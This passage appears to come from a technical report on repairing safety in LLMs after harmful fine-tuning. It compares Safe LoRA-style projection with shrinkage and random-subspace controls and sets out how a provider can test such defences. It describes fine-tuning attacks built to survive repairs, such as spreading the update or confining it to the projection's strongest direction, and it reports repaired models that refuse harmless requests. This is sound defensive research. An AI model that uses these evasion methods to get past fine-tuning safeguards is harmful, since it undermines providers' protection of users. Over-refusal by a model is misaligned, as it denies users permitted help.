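A matched shrinkage control scales each weight matrix's original update to the norm of its projected update, without changing its direction. A random-subspace control instead projects the update onto directions unrelated to alignment training.

Suppose an update has norm 1 and consists of three orthogonal parts. A part with norm 0.6 weakens refusal, a part with norm 0.796 improves performance on the user's task, and a part with norm 0.08 lies along the alignment direction. Projecting onto the alignment direction leaves only the third part, which has 8% of the original norm. The table compares the projected update with the two controls at the same norm.

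| Repair | Norm left | Harmful part | Useful part |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.600 | 0.796 |
| Projection onto the alignment direction | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| Matched shrinkage | 0.08 | 0.048 | 0.064 |
| Random subspace, on average | 0.08 | 0.004 | 0.005 |

If refusal fails once the harmful part exceeds 0.03, the model refuses after projection but not after shrinkage, so the choice of direction made the difference. If the limit is 0.1, the model refuses after both, and the comparison can't show whether direction mattered. A weak attack causes the same problem: if the original update were a third as large, shrinkage would leave a harmful part of 0.016, which is below either limit.

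The last row of the table follows from how random projections behave. A random subspace containing a share p of the output directions keeps, on average, a share p of the update's squared norm, or √p of its norm. To leave 8% of the norm, p must be 0.0064, or about 26 directions out of 4,096. But the average share that survives along any particular direction is only p, so 0.64% of the harmful part remains, compared with 8% after scaling. The rest of the projected update points in new, random directions, which should do little damage if it is small, given Peng and colleagues' result on random changes.

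A projection can therefore beat matched shrinkage even if its subspace has nothing to do with safety. To show that the alignment directions matter, the projection must also beat one onto a random subspace that leaves the update with the same norm.

### Projection and shrinkage on Llama-3.1-8B

Lee and colleagues compared their Safe LoRA-style projection with both kinds of control. They repaired Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after four kinds of harmful fine-tuning, each with 100 harmful examples. Two were ordinary attacks. One trained all seven matrices in each layer for five epochs, and the other trained only the attention matrices for three epochs.

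In the other two attacks, the user expects the provider to delete the update's largest singular directions. The first is the evenly spread attack described earlier. In the second, the user deletes the two largest directions every 25 training steps, so that the harmful behaviour has to develop in the remaining directions. This attack succeeded in two of three runs.

The main projection operator was VVᵀ/σ₁², where σ₁ is the largest singular value of the alignment matrix V. It gives the same cosines and projected directions as Safe LoRA's fast operator, but the projected update has a different length. It leaves the strongest direction of V unchanged and shrinks the others, so it can't lengthen an update. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests refused, with ranges over the successful runs. The untouched model refused 92% to 96%.

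| Repair | Share of norm left | Ordinary, all seven matrices | Ordinary, attention only | Spread update | Repeated deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2–6 |
| Projection, threshold 0.5 | 28–79% | 0–4 | 0 | 2–6 | 82–92 |
| Projection, threshold 0.7 | 17–31% | 52–80 | 6–12 | 94–98 | 94–96 |
| Projection, threshold 1.0 | 8–17% | 88–96 | 80–94 | 94–98 | 92–94 |
| Matched shrinkage | 8–17% | 48–78 | 28–70 | 94–98 | 92–94 |
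| Random subspace | 42–46% | 2–36 | 2–22 | 44–78 | 94–96 |

The shrinkage control matches the projection at a threshold of 1.0, which projects nearly every matrix. Projection did better than shrinkage against both ordinary attacks, with no overlap between their ranges, so shrinkage alone can't explain the whole repair. But shrinkage still restored a substantial amount of refusal, so leaving out this control would have overstated how much the alignment directions contributed to the improvement.

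The random-subspace results are weaker evidence for the alignment directions than they appear. The random projection left 42% to 46% of the norm, more than twice as much as the alignment projection. By the averages above, it would keep 18% to 21% of the harmful part, compared with 8% to 17% after shrinkage. This difference alone could explain why the random subspace did worst against the ordinary attacks. The comparison lacks a control that uses a smaller random subspace and leaves 8% to 17% of the norm. That projection would keep only about 0.6% to 3% of the harmful part, and might have done as well as the alignment projection.

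Projection and shrinkage did equally well against the two attacks designed to survive a repair. These attacks produced updates with an average norm of about 0.23, compared with about 0.61 for the ordinary five-epoch attack. Reducing the spread update to 8% leaves a norm of about 0.018, which may be too small for its direction to matter. Refusal had also returned to the untouched model's level, so projection could not have done better. A shrinkage control matched to the projection at a threshold of 0.7 would have been more informative, because more of the update remained at that threshold.

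These users had also prepared for a different repair. A user who expected the alignment projection could try to confine the update to the strongest direction of V. The projection would leave such an update unchanged, with a cosine of 1, so the update would pass any threshold. The experiment doesn't show whether harmful training can succeed under that restriction.

### The exact operator and the user's task

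Lee and colleagues also tried the exact projector onto V's column space, at thresholds of 0.35 and 1.0, but the refusal rates they compare are for the operator described above. By the algebra given earlier, the exact projector leaves an update unchanged if V's columns span every output direction, as they probably do here for the attention matrices and the feed-forward down matrix. It can remove part of an update to the gate and up matrices, because only these have more outputs (14,336) than inputs (4,096). The exact projector should therefore restore no refusals after attention-only training, barring the numerical effects mentioned earlier.

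All four attacks trained only on harmful examples, so the projection had no useful task to preserve. For their simpler repair, which deletes the largest singular directions, Lee and colleagues measured how much it reduced performance on the user's task. They used nine mixtures of 100 examples, each with 5, 15 or 35 harmful ones, and deleted only as many directions as needed to restore refusal.

The repaired models kept 98% of the improvement in the probability they assigned to the reference answers, but only 28% of the improvement in ROUGE-L, which compares the wording of generated answers with the references. A provider that checked only the probabilities would think the repair had barely reduced performance, while users would receive answers that had lost most of the ROUGE-L gain.

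The choice of matrices also needs a control. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado projected the ten matrices with the lowest cosines, the average attack success rate fell only from 38.3% to 36.5% for Llama and rose from 69.6% to 74.7% for Mistral. In this test, the cosine ranking did not identify a small set of matrices responsible for most of the harm. Projecting ten randomly chosen matrices would show whether the ranking helps.

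### Evidence for a separate safety subspace

An alignment projection can do more than a random one only if weight changes that affect safety lie in different directions from other useful changes. Wei and colleagues (2024) found early support for this using pruning and low-rank edits. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reports that Wei's team located sparse regions of the weights whose removal weakened alignment, but that freezing those regions was not enough to preserve it. Lee and colleagues found the same difficulty with layers.

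In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether developers can make a model safer without harming its other abilities. They trained three chat models on about 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with safe answers, with no general-purpose data. The table compares training all the weights with training a LoRA adapter. The jailbreak column gives the percentage of WildJailbreak prompts that succeeded, and the other columns give accuracy on MMLU (general knowledge) and MATH-500.

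| Model | Training | Jailbreaks | MMLU | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | None | 40.05 | 70.43 | 71.2 |
| | All weights | 0.05 | 67.22 | 60.4 |
| | LoRA | 7.80 | 69.47 | 70.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 18.30 | 54.48 | 45.8 |
| | All weights | 0.05 | 9.34 | 32.6 |
| | LoRA | 0.45 | 53.49 | 45.6 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 56.70 | 56.81 | 10.0 |
| | All weights | 0.00 | 6.25 | 0.4 |
| | LoRA | 7.15 | 53.36 | 12.6 |

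LoRA greatly improved safety with little loss of knowledge or maths ability, except for a drop of about three points on MMLU for Mistral. To explain this, Mou and colleagues compared the directions of the LoRA update with the main directions of the original weight matrix. They report that the two sets of directions were largely orthogonal, more so than when the update was trained on code or financial data.

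The comparison with code and finance matters because two small subspaces of a high-dimensional space are usually almost orthogonal by chance. But the contrast between LoRA and full training may partly reflect update size, since the two runs were not matched for it. The fully trained models also often refused harmless requests, so some of their very low MMLU scores may reflect refusal more than lost knowledge.

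This is indirect evidence for projection. Mou and colleagues show that a safety update can leave existing abilities mostly intact. Safe LoRA instead requires that a user's later update contain a harmful part that the provider can remove without losing the useful part. The results support adding a separately trained safety adapter, as SafeMERGE does, more directly than they support filtering the user's update.

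### Evidence that the directions overlap

Ponkshe and colleagues tested the filtering assumption on five Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each aligned model separately on 20,000 maths problems and on 4,000 harmful examples. They projected each update onto the strongest output directions of V, keeping from 1% to 99% of the directions. Unlike Safe LoRA's fast operator, this projection gives every retained direction equal weight.

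A control experiment projected the same updates onto random subspaces of equal dimension. For both the maths and the harmful updates, the random subspaces retained about as much energy as the alignment subspace, and the amount rose in proportion to the number of directions. The random projections therefore control for how much the alignment projection shrinks the update.

The table shows the results when the projection kept half the directions. The percentages, calculated from the published scores, are the share of the original maths gain, or of the original rise in harmfulness, that remained after projection. The maths percentages are approximate because some of the gains were small.

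| Model | Maths gain, alignment directions | Maths gain, random | Harmfulness, alignment directions | Harmfulness, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 52% | 39% | 56% | 43% |
| Llama-2-7B | 60% | 50% | 52% | 25% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 57% | 43% | 69% | 35% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 36% | 27% | 49% | 28% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 29% | 14% | 44% | 22% |

In every model, the alignment directions preserved more of both the maths gain and the harmful behaviour than random directions did. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any weight change along the alignment directions has a large effect, whether useful or harmful. A projection that keeps the part of the update inside the alignment subspace would therefore have left more harm than a projection onto a random subspace of the same size.

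The strongest projections help to interpret the experiment on Llama-3.1-8B because keeping 1% of the directions leaves about 10% of the update's norm, within the 8% to 17% range that Lee and colleagues studied. At that strength, every model's average harmfulness score on a 5-point scale returned to within 0.09 points of the aligned model's with the alignment directions, and to within 0.03 with random ones. But the models lost almost all of their maths gain. Llama-2-7B scored 21% on maths with the alignment directions and 20% with random ones, compared with 30% before projection and 20% before fine-tuning.

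A strong projection can therefore restore safety without a well-chosen subspace, but it also removes almost everything the user trained for. This makes it more plausible that a smaller random subspace would also have outperformed shrinkage in the Llama-3.1-8B experiment. However, Ponkshe and colleagues trained all the weights for one epoch at a low learning rate, and a random projection might do worse against a stronger attack.

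They also tested the opposite approach, which removes the part of the update inside the alignment subspace. They fine-tuned on 80% maths and 20% harmful examples, and report that harmfulness and maths ability fell together as they removed more directions. Removing the alignment directions hurt maths more than removing random ones did, without reducing harmfulness any faster. With either choice, a provider would give up task performance for safety and gain nothing from targeting the alignment directions.

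### Overlap and separability are different measures

Ponkshe and colleagues also looked for a safety subspace outside the strongest directions of V, by comparing the main directions of different updates. If the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are orthogonal unit vectors spanning two subspaces of dimensions k₁ and k₂, their measure of overlap is

‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂).

The overlap measure is 0 for orthogonal subspaces and 1 when the smaller subspace lies inside the larger one. The harmful and maths updates overlapped more with each other than either did with the alignment update. If alignment and harmful training acted on the same safety directions in opposite ways, one might expect the alignment and harmful updates to overlap most.

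This result is evidence against a large shared safety subspace, but not against a small one. The measure averages over many directions, so if two 100-dimensional subspaces share one direction and are otherwise orthogonal, their overlap is only 0.01. The harmful and maths updates also started from the same aligned model and used similar training settings, which may explain some of their similarity.

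Lee and colleagues identified a single direction in the activations that was associated with refusal. Removing it throughout the model cut refusal from 92–99% to 2–6%, while removing a random direction had no effect. Adding the direction back to damaged models worked less well. On Llama, the best setting restored refusal to only 37%. On Qwen, one setting restored it to 98%, but the model then also refused 66% of plainly harmless requests. Refusal may depend on this direction, but the direction isn't a reliable target for repair.

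Ponkshe and colleagues found that harmful and harmless prompts produced activations in overlapping subspaces, with no distinct region for harmful ones. This is compatible with the earlier result that classifiers could separate the two kinds of prompt even after harmful training, because subspace overlap does not measure whether a classifier can separate the prompts. If every harmful prompt had the activation (1, 0) and every harmless one had (−1, 0), both sets would span the same line and have an overlap of 1, yet a classifier could separate them perfectly by the sign of the first coordinate.

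Projecting onto that line would keep both sets unchanged, and projecting away from it would erase both. To tell them apart, a repair has to use the sign, as ASCENT does for components of the weight update. Seth and colleagues point out that the more narrowly a repair targets part of a model, the more it depends on locating safety correctly. Even if refusal depends on a few identifiable directions, a provider can't assume that projecting the user's update onto the alignment subspace will separate harmful changes from useful ones.

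## Testing a defence before relying on it

Published results can't show whether a defence will work on a particular provider's models and fine-tuning jobs, so the provider has to test it. The test has six steps:

1. Decide which users the defence has to deal with.
2. Choose which training settings to vary, and over what range.
3. Train undefended models at those settings, to serve as references.
4. Fix the defence's own settings, then apply it.
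5. Measure safety and task performance on the same models.
6. State the range of settings in which the defence held.

### Users and references

If all of a provider's customers resemble the hospital, it can train on harmless data and mainly measure how much the defence worsens their results. To test for customers like the company with scraped chats, it can mix a few harmful examples into a useful dataset. To test against a user who intends harm, it needs to use the most harmful dataset it would accept and design training runs to get round the defence. Lee and colleagues put this test first among the five checks they recommend. They attacked two defences this way, freezing layers and deleting the largest singular directions, and in both cases the model then refused almost nothing.

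Each undefended reference should have the same data, learning rate, number of steps and random seed as the defended model, so that it shows whether there was any damage to repair. In their repair tests, Lee and colleagues counted an attack only if the original model refused at least 50% of harmful requests and the attacked model at most 20%. Of 27 attacks, 26 qualified. They left out Mistral-7B-Instruct because it refused only 16% to 18% of the requests before any training. But a provider testing harmless data should keep every run, because it also needs to know how often ordinary training does damage.

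### Counting the runs

A test's settings can decide its result. Zloczower and colleagues describe an earlier study by Qi, Wei and colleagues, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, which re-examined two defences that developers apply before releasing a model. RepNoise pushes the model's activations on harmful answers towards random noise, and TAR trains the model against simulated attacks. The study overturned conclusions from the original evaluations by repeating the attacks with other random seeds, or by changing the training software, learning-rate schedule, prompt template or data. Neither defence projects updates as Safe LoRA does, but testing Safe LoRA with only one seed and one training recipe could mislead in the same way.

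Suppose a provider trains on 1,000 examples in batches of 10, so that one epoch takes 100 steps, and varies the following:

| Setting | Values | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Training length | 100, 300, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 steps | 300 steps |
| Peak learning rate | 2 × 10⁻⁵, 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Trained matrices | Attention only, or all seven in each layer | Attention only |
| Harmful fraction | 0%, 1%, 5%, 15% and 35% | 5% |
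| Random seed | Three seeds | All three |

Trying every combination takes 5 × 3 × 2 × 5 × 3 = 450 training runs. Varying one factor at a time from the baseline takes 36. The baseline is one setting, and the alternatives add four training lengths, two learning rates, one set of matrices and four harmful fractions, which makes 12 settings with three seeds each.

The smaller design leaves out 138 of the 150 combinations, including every case where two factors change together. Suppose a repair leaves some harmful change behind, and refusal fails if this remainder grows to three times its baseline size. If the longest run and the highest learning rate each double the remainder on their own, the model passes both tests. A user who combines the two would multiply it by four, and refusal would fail.

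In Yi and colleagues' SafeInstr results, longer training weakened the defence when 25% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, but not when 5% was. Testing different training lengths only at the 5% baseline would miss this interaction.

Adding a few demanding combinations catches many such cases. The four factors form six pairs, so the provider can run one setting for each pair, with both factors at their most demanding values, and one setting with all four at theirs. This adds 21 runs, for a total of 57. The most demanding value isn't always obvious, though. The Safe LoRA-style projection described earlier, at a threshold of 0.7, restored less refusal after attention-only training than after a longer run on all seven matrices. Repeating the four-factor setting with attention-only training would show which is more demanding, and would take three more runs.

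Saving checkpoints during training further reduces the number of runs needed. Zloczower and colleagues saved 21 checkpoints from each run. If the provider trains every model for 2,000 steps and saves it at all five training lengths, the one-factor design needs eight settings, or 24 runs, and the provider can also see how training length interacts with each of the other factors. The full design needs 90 runs instead of 450.

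A checkpoint saved during a long run differs slightly from the result of a short run, because most training schedules raise the learning rate at the start and lower it towards the end. At step 100, the rate may still be rising in a 2,000-step run, whereas a 100-step run has finished its schedule. A constant learning rate removes the difference, but users may not train that way. The provider can check a few checkpoints against separate short runs.

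### Applying the defence

Post-hoc repairs can share the same trained models. To compare two repairs at three strengths each, a provider edits each of the 36 models six times and gets 216 repaired models with no further training. The matched shrinkage control can also use the 36 trained models. Sharing also makes the comparison fairer, because an unusually damaging seed affects both repairs.

A training-time constraint needs a separate set of 36 runs for each strength. Seth and colleagues pair each of these defences with an undefended run of the same number of steps, since a defended model could otherwise look safer only because it trained for less time.

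With so many repaired models, testing becomes most of the work. At 1,000 prompts per model, the 216 repaired models and 36 references produce 252,000 answers to score.

The provider should choose the repair's strength on one group of runs and report results from another. Otherwise it may pick a strength that happened to suit those seeds and prompts. The choice can matter a great deal, as a medical example from Seth and colleagues shows. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 patient-doctor consultations, which lowered its refusal rate on HarmBench from 87.0% to 57.5%. They then tried task arithmetic, which adds a multiple of the alignment matrix V to the weights. In a separate run at full strength, refusal fell to 13.5% and accuracy on medical questions fell to 20.7%. At a fifth of that strength, refusal rose to 72.0% and accuracy was 50.0%, almost unchanged from 50.6% before the repair.

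### Two safety scorers can disagree

Lee and colleagues scored 91,090 answers to harmful requests in two ways. They searched the first 400 characters of each answer for standard refusal phrases and had Llama-Guard-3-8B judge whether the answer was unsafe. The two methods disagreed on 9,653 answers, or 10.6%. In 8,917 of these cases, the answer contained no refusal phrase but the judge rated it safe. The other 736 answers contained a refusal phrase but the judge rated them unsafe, which could happen if a model apologised and then complied.

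A provider can't calculate the refusal rate by subtracting the unsafe rate from 100%. It should report both rates and read a sample of the answers that were counted as both refusals and unsafe, or as neither.

Judge models make mistakes, especially when fine-tuning has damaged the tested model's ability to write. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Qwen-3-4B on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions with single-letter answers. The model then answered many harmful requests with a single letter too, and Llama Guard rated many of these replies unsafe. In another example, the judge flagged the one-word answer "FALSE" to a request for help with destroying evidence. These scores made the models look dangerous even though they had lost the ability to answer.

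Perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, can reveal such failures. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting it with every safety score. However, it can miss repetition, because a model that repeats "I'm sorry" indefinitely produces very predictable text. Lee and colleagues found this weakness in their own filter and added a check on how many three-word sequences in an answer were distinct. Of 28,417 answers that had passed as coherent refusals, 1,273 failed this check, most of them from an experiment that edited activations.

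Even a fairly accurate judge can hide a real improvement when harmful answers are rare. Suppose 3% of a model's answers are harmful, and the judge flags 90% of the harmful answers and 5% of the safe ones. The reported rate is then about 7.6%. If a defence halves the true rate to 1.5%, the reported rate falls only to 6.3%, because most of the flagged answers are still false alarms.

The number of prompts also limits how low a failure rate a test can establish. If a model refuses all 50 requests in a test, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If it refuses all 1,000 requests in a larger test, that upper bound falls to about 0.3%.

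### A high refusal rate can hide a useless model

One activation repair that Lee and colleagues tried on Qwen restored refusal of harmful requests to 98%, but the repaired model also refused 66% of harmless requests, while the original model had refused none. A weight projection needs to be tested on harmless requests for the same reason.

Lee and colleagues judged their tests of deleting singular directions by a rule that a provider could adopt. A repair succeeded if it restored at least 80% of the original refusal rate and raised refusal of harmless requests by no more than 10 percentage points. When the training data included a useful task, the repaired model also had to outperform the original model on that task.

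That last condition is easy to meet, since a repair could pass after destroying nearly everything the user trained for. A stricter rule would set a minimum for the share of the task gain that survives:

(repaired score − original score) / (undefended score − original score).

### Comparing models that users would choose

In June 2026, Vishnubhotla and colleagues argued that safety tests should start by choosing training settings that suit the task. Practitioners usually choose a learning rate, adapter and number of epochs based on how well the model performs on held-out examples. Many safety papers set these without aiming for task performance, so they may test models that nobody would deploy.

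To show the effect, they applied Safe LoRA to models trained on four tasks with checkable answers. For each task, they tried four LoRA settings and up to five epochs. They selected the most accurate undefended model, then the safest and the most accurate Safe LoRA models. For some of the 16 combinations of model and task, the table gives task accuracy followed by the percentage of answers Llama Guard rated harmful. Science10k is a set of science questions with worked reasoning.

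| Model and task | Before fine-tuning | No defence | Safest with Safe LoRA | Most accurate with Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 45.9 / 5.1 | 68.5 / 6.9 | 49.7 / 2.5 | 67.8 / 3.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Science10k | 48.1 / 5.1 | 74.1 / 3.6 | 67.7 / 3.3 | 69.9 / 6.7 |
| Qwen-3-4B, GSM8K | 57.7 / 27.0 | 72.8 / 8.5 | 78.1 / 6.6 | 79.1 / 6.9 |
| Qwen-3-8B, Science10k | 23.7 / 6.8 | 77.7 / 5.7 | 67.8 / 6.6 | 75.9 / 9.7 |
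| Qwen-3-4B, ARC | 78.2 / 27.0 | 86.9 / 48.7 | 84.8 / 4.5 | 85.9 / 5.8 |

In the first row, the safest Safe LoRA model kept only 17% of the improvement in maths, while the most accurate one kept 97%. Their rates of harmful answers differed by 0.7 percentage points, or about a dozen answers out of 1,840. A provider that chose by safety alone would lose most of the improvement from the user's training for a very small gain in safety.

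On Science10k, choosing the most accurate Safe LoRA model would have given lower accuracy and lower safety than using no defence for both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3-8B. In five of the 16 combinations, the most accurate Safe LoRA model gave more harmful answers than the most accurate undefended model, though one of these differences was only 0.03 points. The large improvement on ARC probably reflects restored writing ability as well as safety, since the judge had trouble with single-letter answers.

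The comparison still favours Safe LoRA in one respect, because the "safest" column takes the lowest harmfulness score among the available checkpoints and no column does the same for the undefended model. Some of the apparent benefit could therefore come from choosing the best of many scores. A provider should select defended and undefended models by the same rule, then test both on new prompts.

### The choice of harmful requests

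The choice of test requests can also reverse the result. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used 1,840 requests from four sources. After training on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B gave far fewer harmful answers than before on SORRY-Bench, but more on a set of clearly malicious requests from BeaverTails.

Seth and colleagues saw an even larger gap in Llama-3.1-8B, which refused 79.5% of HarmBench requests and 22.1% of AdvBench requests after medical training. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, because they used a judge model for HarmBench and a list of refusal phrases for AdvBench. A provider should report each score separately, because an average would hide the low refusal rate on AdvBench.

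General benchmarks can also miss the harm that matters most in a particular job. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. On prompts designed to elicit unfair lending, refusal fell from 8.3% to zero, and the share of answers that used a protected characteristic, such as sex or religion, to justify a decision rose from 66.7% to 95.8%.

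Repairing the weights raised general refusal to 93.5%, above its original level, so a provider that tested only general refusal would have called the repair a success. But 91.7% of the lending answers still showed this bias. Adding inference-time steering lowered that to 83.3%.

### Repairs compared in one library

Comparisons between defences are easier to interpret when the models, prompts and scorers are the same. In September 2026, Seth and colleagues released SafeTune, a software library that tests many defences with the same procedure. It is a different project from the data-mixing defence of the same name in the table of longer training runs.

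Fine-tuning four models on up to five kinds of harmless data gave 16 combinations. The refusal rate for harmful requests, averaged over seven test sets, fell in 15 of the 16. Training on maths lowered it by at most 5.6 percentage points. Training on code lowered it by 64.5 points in Llama-3.2-3B but only 0.3 in Qwen-3-4B, so the subject of the data was a poor predictor of how much refusal fell.

The table shows the average refusal rate, in per cent, for four combinations. NPO (negative preference optimisation) trains a finished model to make unwanted answers less likely. Some SafeGrad results are labelled "SafeGrad/Vaccine".

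| Model and data | Before fine-tuning | No defence | Task arithmetic | SafeGrad | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 80.3 | 77.5 | 96.7 | 93.7 | 93.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, legal | 80.3 | 51.9 | 72.8 | 93.6 | 82.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 80.3 | 51.1 | 71.1 | 95.0 | 98.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, code | 78.1 | 13.6 | 68.0 | 89.0 | 99.1 |

Task arithmetic, which takes seconds, did best where training had done little damage. SafeGrad and NPO did better in the other three cases, but both require more training. SafeGrad also starts again from the aligned model, while task arithmetic and NPO repair an already damaged model, so the columns aren't directly comparable.

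Most of the repaired models refused more than the aligned model did before fine-tuning. This could be better safety or over-refusal, and the comparison lists no refusal rates for harmless requests. Seth and colleagues had complete task measurements only for the maths and legal models, so NPO's very high scores after code training are weak evidence of whether those models could still write code.

In the experiments that measured task performance, SafeGrad scored 8.9 points higher on GSM8K than undefended training, and Safe LoRA matched that gain. Another repair, SCRUB, reduced the GSM8K score to zero, which a refusal score would not have revealed. These results come from one epoch of training with one random seed, so they don't show how the repairs would perform after longer training.

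### Stating the range and adding other safeguards

A useful claim includes the test conditions. For example, a provider might write, "On this model, with attention-only adapters and learning rates up to 5 × 10⁻⁵, the repair restored at least 80% of original refusal for up to 1,000 steps and 50 harmful examples, in all three seeds." The provider can make this claim only if it tested those limits together. It should also report where the defence failed, as Lee and colleagues recommend.

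If the defence never failed, the test may have been too short. Zloczower and colleagues cite a rule from research on adversarial attacks that testers should check that doubling the length of an attack doesn't make it more successful. If harmfulness is still rising between 1,000 and 2,000 steps, the provider has no basis for claiming that the defence holds at 4,000.

Data screening helps most when a defence works only below a certain number of harmful examples. The provider has to test the filter and the defence together, since the examples that the filter misses may be unusually hard for the defence too. Output monitoring, which checks the model's answers once it is in use, can catch failures that the test prompts didn't trigger, such as behaviour that depends on a hidden phrase. In the finance example, Seth and colleagues also filtered the model's outputs but did not measure the filter's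 separate effect, so a provider would have to measure the effect of its own filter.

| Pattern of results | What the provider may claim | What to do or add |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal recovers, the task gain survives and over-refusal doesn't rise, in every tested combination | Protection within the tested range | Reject jobs outside the range, and monitor outputs for untested triggers |
| The defence works with a few harmful examples and fails with more | Protection against accidental contamination up to the tested number | Screen data, and check how many harmful examples the filter misses |
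| The defence works in short runs and fails in longer ones | Protection up to the tested number of steps and learning rate | Cap both, or monitor outputs if longer jobs are allowed |
| The defence fails when the user trains to get round it | Protection against accidental harm only | Screen data and monitor outputs, or refuse jobs from untrusted users |
| Refusal recovers but most of the task gain disappears | A return towards the aligned model | Try a weaker repair, or screen the data and retrain |
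| Matched shrinkage works equally well | A benefit from making the update smaller, with no evidence for the chosen directions | Use the simpler method, or test at a strength that leaves more of the update |
| The model refuses many harmless requests too | No safe and useful repair | Change the settings and repeat the test |
| Scorers or sets of requests disagree | Only the separate results, each with its measure named | Read the disputed answers, and monitor outputs if the model is already in use |
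| Random seeds give very different results | No dependable protection | Run more seeds, and plan for the worst result |
| The undefended models stay safe | Nothing about protection, only what the defence costs | Test with more damaging data or longer training |
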